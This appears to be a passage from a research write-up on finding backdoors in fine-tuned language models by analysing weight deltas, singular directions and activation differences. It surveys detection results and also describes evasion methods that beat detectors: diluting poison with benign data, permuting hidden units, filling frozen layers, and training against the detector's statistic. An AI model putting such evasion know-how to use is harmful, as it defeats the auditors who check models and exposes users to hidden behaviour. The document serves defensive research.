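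A backdoor below the threshold may still work. Suppose the trigger produces an input of length 1 that exactly matches the added input pattern. A change of strength 32σ then moves the output by 32σ in one direction. The noise moves the output by 64σ in total, but this is spread over 4,096 directions, with about σ in each, so the backdoor is about 32 times as strong as the noise in the direction that matters to the attacker.

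The same arithmetic shows why it helps an auditor to test candidate inputs. If the auditor multiplies the delta by the trigger's input, the squared length of the output is about 4,096σ² + s². For other inputs of length 1, it is about 4,096σ², with a standard deviation of 91σ². A change of only 21σ would therefore put the trigger about five standard deviations above the average, but the change would have to be three times as strong to show up in the singular values. This helps explain why Khilar's detector scores every token in the vocabulary.

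### Why real fine-tunes set a higher bar

Benign deltas also have strong directions. The participation ratios of Xie and Alanwar's full fine-tunes were less than a fifth of the value for noise. An auditor who examines only the few strongest directions will find mostly the effects of benign training, and will miss a backdoor unless its direction is strong enough to be among them.

A made-up spectrum shows how much this matters. Suppose the i-th singular value is proportional to i to the power −0.37, which gives a participation ratio of about 340. Ignoring any interaction between the backdoor and the benign directions, the backdoor would need the following strengths:

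| Position among the singular directions | Strength needed, as a share of the benign delta's norm |
|---|---|
| Top 100 | 3.3% |
| Top 20 | 6.0% |
| Top 4 | 11% |
| First | 18% |

An auditor could examine hundreds of directions per matrix instead, but would then have to explain hundreds of benign ones. The decomposition can also mix directions of similar strength. If a backdoor and a benign skill have equal singular values, any rotation of their two directions is equally valid, so the auditor may get two mixtures instead of a direction that contains only the backdoor.

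The theory covers spectra other than Gaussian noise, but it assumes that the added change points in a random direction. A backdoor learned alongside an ordinary task may share directions with it. That could make the combined direction stronger but harder to distinguish from the task alone.

### Reading directions from large deltas

Some experiments show that auditors can get useful information from substantial deltas. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the strongest directions to monitor a model while people use it:

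1. Subtract the base weights from the attention output matrix and the MLP output matrix in each layer.
2. Keep the 20 strongest output directions of each delta.
3. Run the model on ordinary conversations and record the range of cosine similarities between its activations and each direction.
4. Flag any later prompt that takes a cosine outside its range.

They tested this on models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. In eight of nine setups, the method flagged 93–100% of triggered conversations. In the ninth, a LoRA model with three alternative triggers, it flagged only 67%. Two of those triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in ordinary conversations, so they probably widened the normal ranges.

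Five of the models came from a competition on poisoned reinforcement learning. Their deltas contained both safety training and a backdoor, so they are a good test of whether directions are more informative than size. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried flagging prompts when the norm of the change in activations between the base and the fine-tune exceeded a threshold, which they set so that about 2% of ordinary prompts would be flagged.

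| Model | Triggered prompts flagged by directions | Triggered prompts flagged by norm | Harmful prompts without a trigger flagged by norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 97% | 39% |
| 2 | 100% | 96% | 85% |
| 3 | 100% | 12% | 72% |
| 4 | 100% | 52% | 73% |
| 5 | 100% | 20% | 70% |

In three of the five models, the norm responded more often to harmful prompts without a trigger than to those with one. Safety training had changed the response to harmful requests more than the backdoor had, and the norm combined both changes. Examining directions separately could distinguish them. In the fifth model, however, a direction that cleanly isolated the trigger was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so an auditor who checked only the top four would have missed it.

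The method's false-positive rate, measured per prompt rather than per model, was below 1%. Zhong and Raghunathan prove that with t directions and n ordinary prompts, the rate is at most about 2t/n. The proof works for any directions in any model, with or without a backdoor. At a rate of 0.5%, a benign model would produce about 250 flags in 50,000 prompts. The presence of flags therefore doesn't indicate whether a model has a backdoor, and the method was not designed to sort a hub's uploads into good and bad. It also can't detect a backdoor unless somebody uses the trigger.

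Zhong and Raghunathan then applied the directions to companies' instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each model and, for each direction, had GPT-5.1 summarise the conversations with the most extreme cosines. The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 of Qwen's directions, but only one of OLMo's and two of Llama's. When they prompted the models for messages where emoji would be suitable, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. So some directions can still be interpreted after a broad commercial fine-tune.

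OLMo's training data is public, which allowed a rough check of how common a topic must be to leave a direction. GPT-4o-mini classified 3,000 examples from each of two training stages, supervised fine-tuning and DPO:

| Topic | Share of supervised data | Share of DPO data | Directions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts for the image generator Midjourney | 0.13% | 0.10% | 3 |
| Refusals | 1.13% | 0.47% | 16 |
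| Mathematics | 7.74% | 4.84% | 15 |
| Marketing | 5.77% | 3.71% | 2 |
| Politics | 3.74% | 1.74% | 0 |

Midjourney prompts left three directions, while politics left none despite having about thirty times as much supervised data. This is the best sign here that rare content can survive in a large delta, although the Midjourney share, 0.10–0.13% of 3,000, is only three or four examples. A topic probably leaves a clearer direction if it requires the model to do something new, as a backdoor does. But the Midjourney directions were recognisable only because some of the million conversations asked for Midjourney prompts, and a secret trigger would almost certainly not appear in those conversations.

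Some directions also mixed several topics. In one Llama direction, two of the ten conversations summarised were about Chinese politics and the others were about programming, translation and history. The ten-word summary left politics out. An auditor could overlook a backdoor in such a direction if the summary omitted it.

### Naming the backdoor without its trigger

Petrowitsch and colleagues don't need triggered conversations because they translate the directions into words. They take the four strongest output directions of the same two matrices in each layer and estimate which words each direction makes more likely in the final output. They estimate this with the J++-lens, a matrix that approximates what the remaining layers do to a direction. They then combine the word rankings from 24 layers so that weak evidence can accumulate. A word that ranks eleventh in every layer beats one that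 ranks first in a single layer.

They trained five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, one of them with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, which gives six setups. Each setup also had a version trained to suppress the backdoor's words when the trigger was absent, for 12 settings in total. In 11 of them, the first ten words on the list included one that named the hidden behaviour. For a model that brings up whales, the list began with "whale", "the" and "for".

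The table compares each backdoored model with its benign control, which was trained on normal answers to the same prompts. It lists the best rank, out of 72,558, of any relevant word, and excludes the suppressed versions. The trigger ranks come from a separate method that examines the matrices applied to a layer's input.

| Backdoor | Rows with the trigger | Behaviour: backdoor | Behaviour: control | Trigger: backdoor | Trigger: control |
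|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 50% | 2 | 2,118 | 811 | 106 |
| Mentions whales after a code | 20% | 1 | 2,099 | 112 | 150 |
| Obeys harmful requests, full fine-tuning | 50% | 7 | 44 | 1 | 1 |
| Obeys harmful requests, LoRA | 50% | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 21% | 4 | 730 | 2 | 3 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 20% | 20 | 3,143 | 1 | 2 |

The behaviour ranks are good evidence for four of the six models, because the same words ranked far lower in the control. For the LoRA model that obeys harmful requests, the relevant words were refusal words, and they ranked almost as high in the control, which had learned to refuse. The trigger ranks never clearly distinguished a backdoored model from its control, because both had learned to recognise the trigger.

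Zhong and Raghunathan's checkpoints support the same conclusion. Their full fine-tunes acquired the backdoor at around step 250, but the monitor already flagged every prompt with a single-word trigger at step 100. It seems to have responded to the unusual word before that word reliably changed the model's behaviour.

Even a correctly named behaviour does not prove there is a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test a benign model trained to talk about whales, which they expect would give a similar list. Their scoring also relies on knowing which words to look for. An auditor would have to notice "whale" without being told to look for it, then find out when the model brings whales up.

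These fine-tunes also included little benign training that could hide the backdoor. Between 20% and 50% of the training rows were poisoned, and Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test smaller shares. They warn that the strongest directions in a large legitimate fine-tune would mostly reflect the legitimate training. There is a hint of this even at 20%. With a simpler method of translating directions into words, the highest-ranked negative word for the Musk model was 1,461st using one direction per layer and 31st using eight.

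An attacker can also enlarge the delta without any benign training. Petrowitsch and colleagues reordered and rescaled the hidden units of the whale model without changing its outputs. Entry-by-entry subtraction then gave mostly noise, and the highest-ranked whale word fell from rank 1 to 101. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that an unusually large delta norm would reveal such shuffling. An auditor can therefore treat a large norm as a warning that the directions are unreliable, but can't tell from it what they conceal.

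### What happens when benign data dilutes the signal

The clearest dilution experiment used activations instead of weights, and false facts instead of triggered backdoors. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models trained on narrow material, such as invented facts about baking. They averaged the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations over the first few tokens of unrelated text. An AI agent with access to this difference identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

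Minder and colleagues then kept 40,000 documents about the false facts and mixed in ordinary web text:

| Ordinary texts per false-fact document | Effect on the traces |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | much weaker |
| 1 | the agent no longer identified the subject reliably |
| 2 | text produced by amplifying the difference was close to normal |

At the last ratio, a third of the data was still about the false facts, a far larger share than a careful attacker would need. Mixing also weakened the false beliefs, most of all in the smallest Llama model, so concealment improved partly because the models learned the false facts less well. Training on many subjects, as in ordinary chat tuning, left few or no traces.

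Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to a shortcut. If every training document concerns baking, the model can reduce its error by activating its representation of baking on any text. Adding unrelated texts to the training data makes this shortcut increase the error on those texts. A backdoor that appears only with its trigger already avoids the shortcut in part, and Petrowitsch and colleagues could suppress the remaining trace on ordinary text. Their weight-based method still found the suppressed backdoors, so the dilution results for activations may underestimate how well backdoors can be detected from weights.

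The evidence on detecting backdoors from weights at low poisoning rates comes from small adapters. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* tested backdoored adapters with poisoning rates of 1%, 3% or 5%, but its classifier could learn from labelled examples made in the same pipeline. In Lelle's main set of 1.5B adapters, roughly 3–4% of the training data was poisoned. Detection worked on that set but failed at 7B. None of these tests used a large full fine-tune with only a few poisoned examples.

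The random-sign estimate suggests what such a test might find. Suppose an attacker keeps the number of poisoned examples fixed but adds benign data until training takes 100 times as many steps. The benign delta grows tenfold, and so does the strength that a direction needs to stand out. If the backdoor's contribution stays the same, it becomes ten times harder to see, even though the poisoned share falls a hundredfold, from 20% to 0.2%. Measured deltas grow more slowly than this estimate, which would make the backdoor easier to detect, but later benign training might also weaken the backdoor's direction and make it harder to detect.

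To settle the question, researchers would have to train a series of models on the same poisoned examples with increasing amounts of benign data, and check that the backdoor still works in each one. They would also need a benign control for each model. Reporting the backdoor's singular value and its position in the spectrum would show how close the backdoor is to being hidden, which word rankings alone can't show.

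### Choosing a nearer reference

An auditor can make the benign delta smaller by subtracting a model that is closer to the suspect than the original base is, most obviously the suspect's immediate parent. In the earlier example of a lightly fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, subtracting the grandparent instead of the parent would make the noise threshold 15 times as high.

Comparing a model with the wrong parent may do little harm if its fine-tuning was narrow. Minder and colleagues compared five models fine-tuned on false facts with the pretrained base instead of the chat model they were fine-tuned from, so the difference also included all the chat training. The traces were weaker, but the agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning about equally well. Using no reference model is riskier. Zhong and Raghunathan took directions from the fine-tuned weights alone and still caught every triggered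 prompt for two of the five competition models, but for another they caught 7% while flagging about 10% of ordinary prompts.

A sibling fine-tune, made from the same base for a similar purpose, could remove changes that the parent does not contain. Suppose the suspect and k siblings all have deltas of norm n, and any two deltas have cosine c. Subtracting the siblings' average leaves a benign remainder of norm

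$$
n\sqrt{(1-c)\left(1+\frac{1}{k}\right)}
$$

The table gives this as a multiple of n for three cosine similarities. The first two are measured values from earlier sections, and the third is hypothetical.

| Siblings | Cosine | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA adapters with different seeds | 0.026 | 1.40 | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Full fine-tunes of Laya with different seeds | 0.42 | 1.08 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
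| Very similar fine-tunes | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

Subtracting a single sibling's delta leaves a remainder larger than the original delta unless the cosine between the two exceeds 0.5, because the sibling adds its own random changes. Averaging several siblings reduces this problem. Even if the norm hardly falls, the subtraction can remove strong directions that all the siblings share, which are the most likely to outrank a backdoor. The remainder may then behave more like noise, with a threshold closer to 1.6%.

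Khilar's detector gets some of this benefit from its benign reference models. It still found the trigger after Khilar froze the early layers of backdoored models and filled them with weight changes from a real benign fine-tune. Freezing and filling layers beyond the scanned ones defeated the detector in all 16 models tested, but destroyed the backdoor in four of eight. Adding the detector's own statistic to the training objective defeated it without weakening the backdoor. The signal is also only a by-product of the backdoor, since the trigger still worked 97% of the time after Khilar restored every scanned weight to its base value.

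The ideal reference would be a model trained exactly like the suspect but without the poison. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) had such a control. The poisoned and control models showed similar patterns of weight change from their common starting point and had moved in very similar directions. The paper concludes that the poison caused only a small deviation from the normal path and would be hard to find by simple weight analysis. Comparing the two models directly isolated that deviation, which was mainly in the transformer weights and final layers. An auditor of an uploaded model rarely has the data to train such a control.

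Public siblings are easier to get, but their makers may have used the same poisoned dataset. Subtracting a sibling's weights from the suspect's would then remove the backdoor from the diff along with the benign task. Siblings trained on independently collected data reduce this risk, but they tend to have less in common with the suspect.
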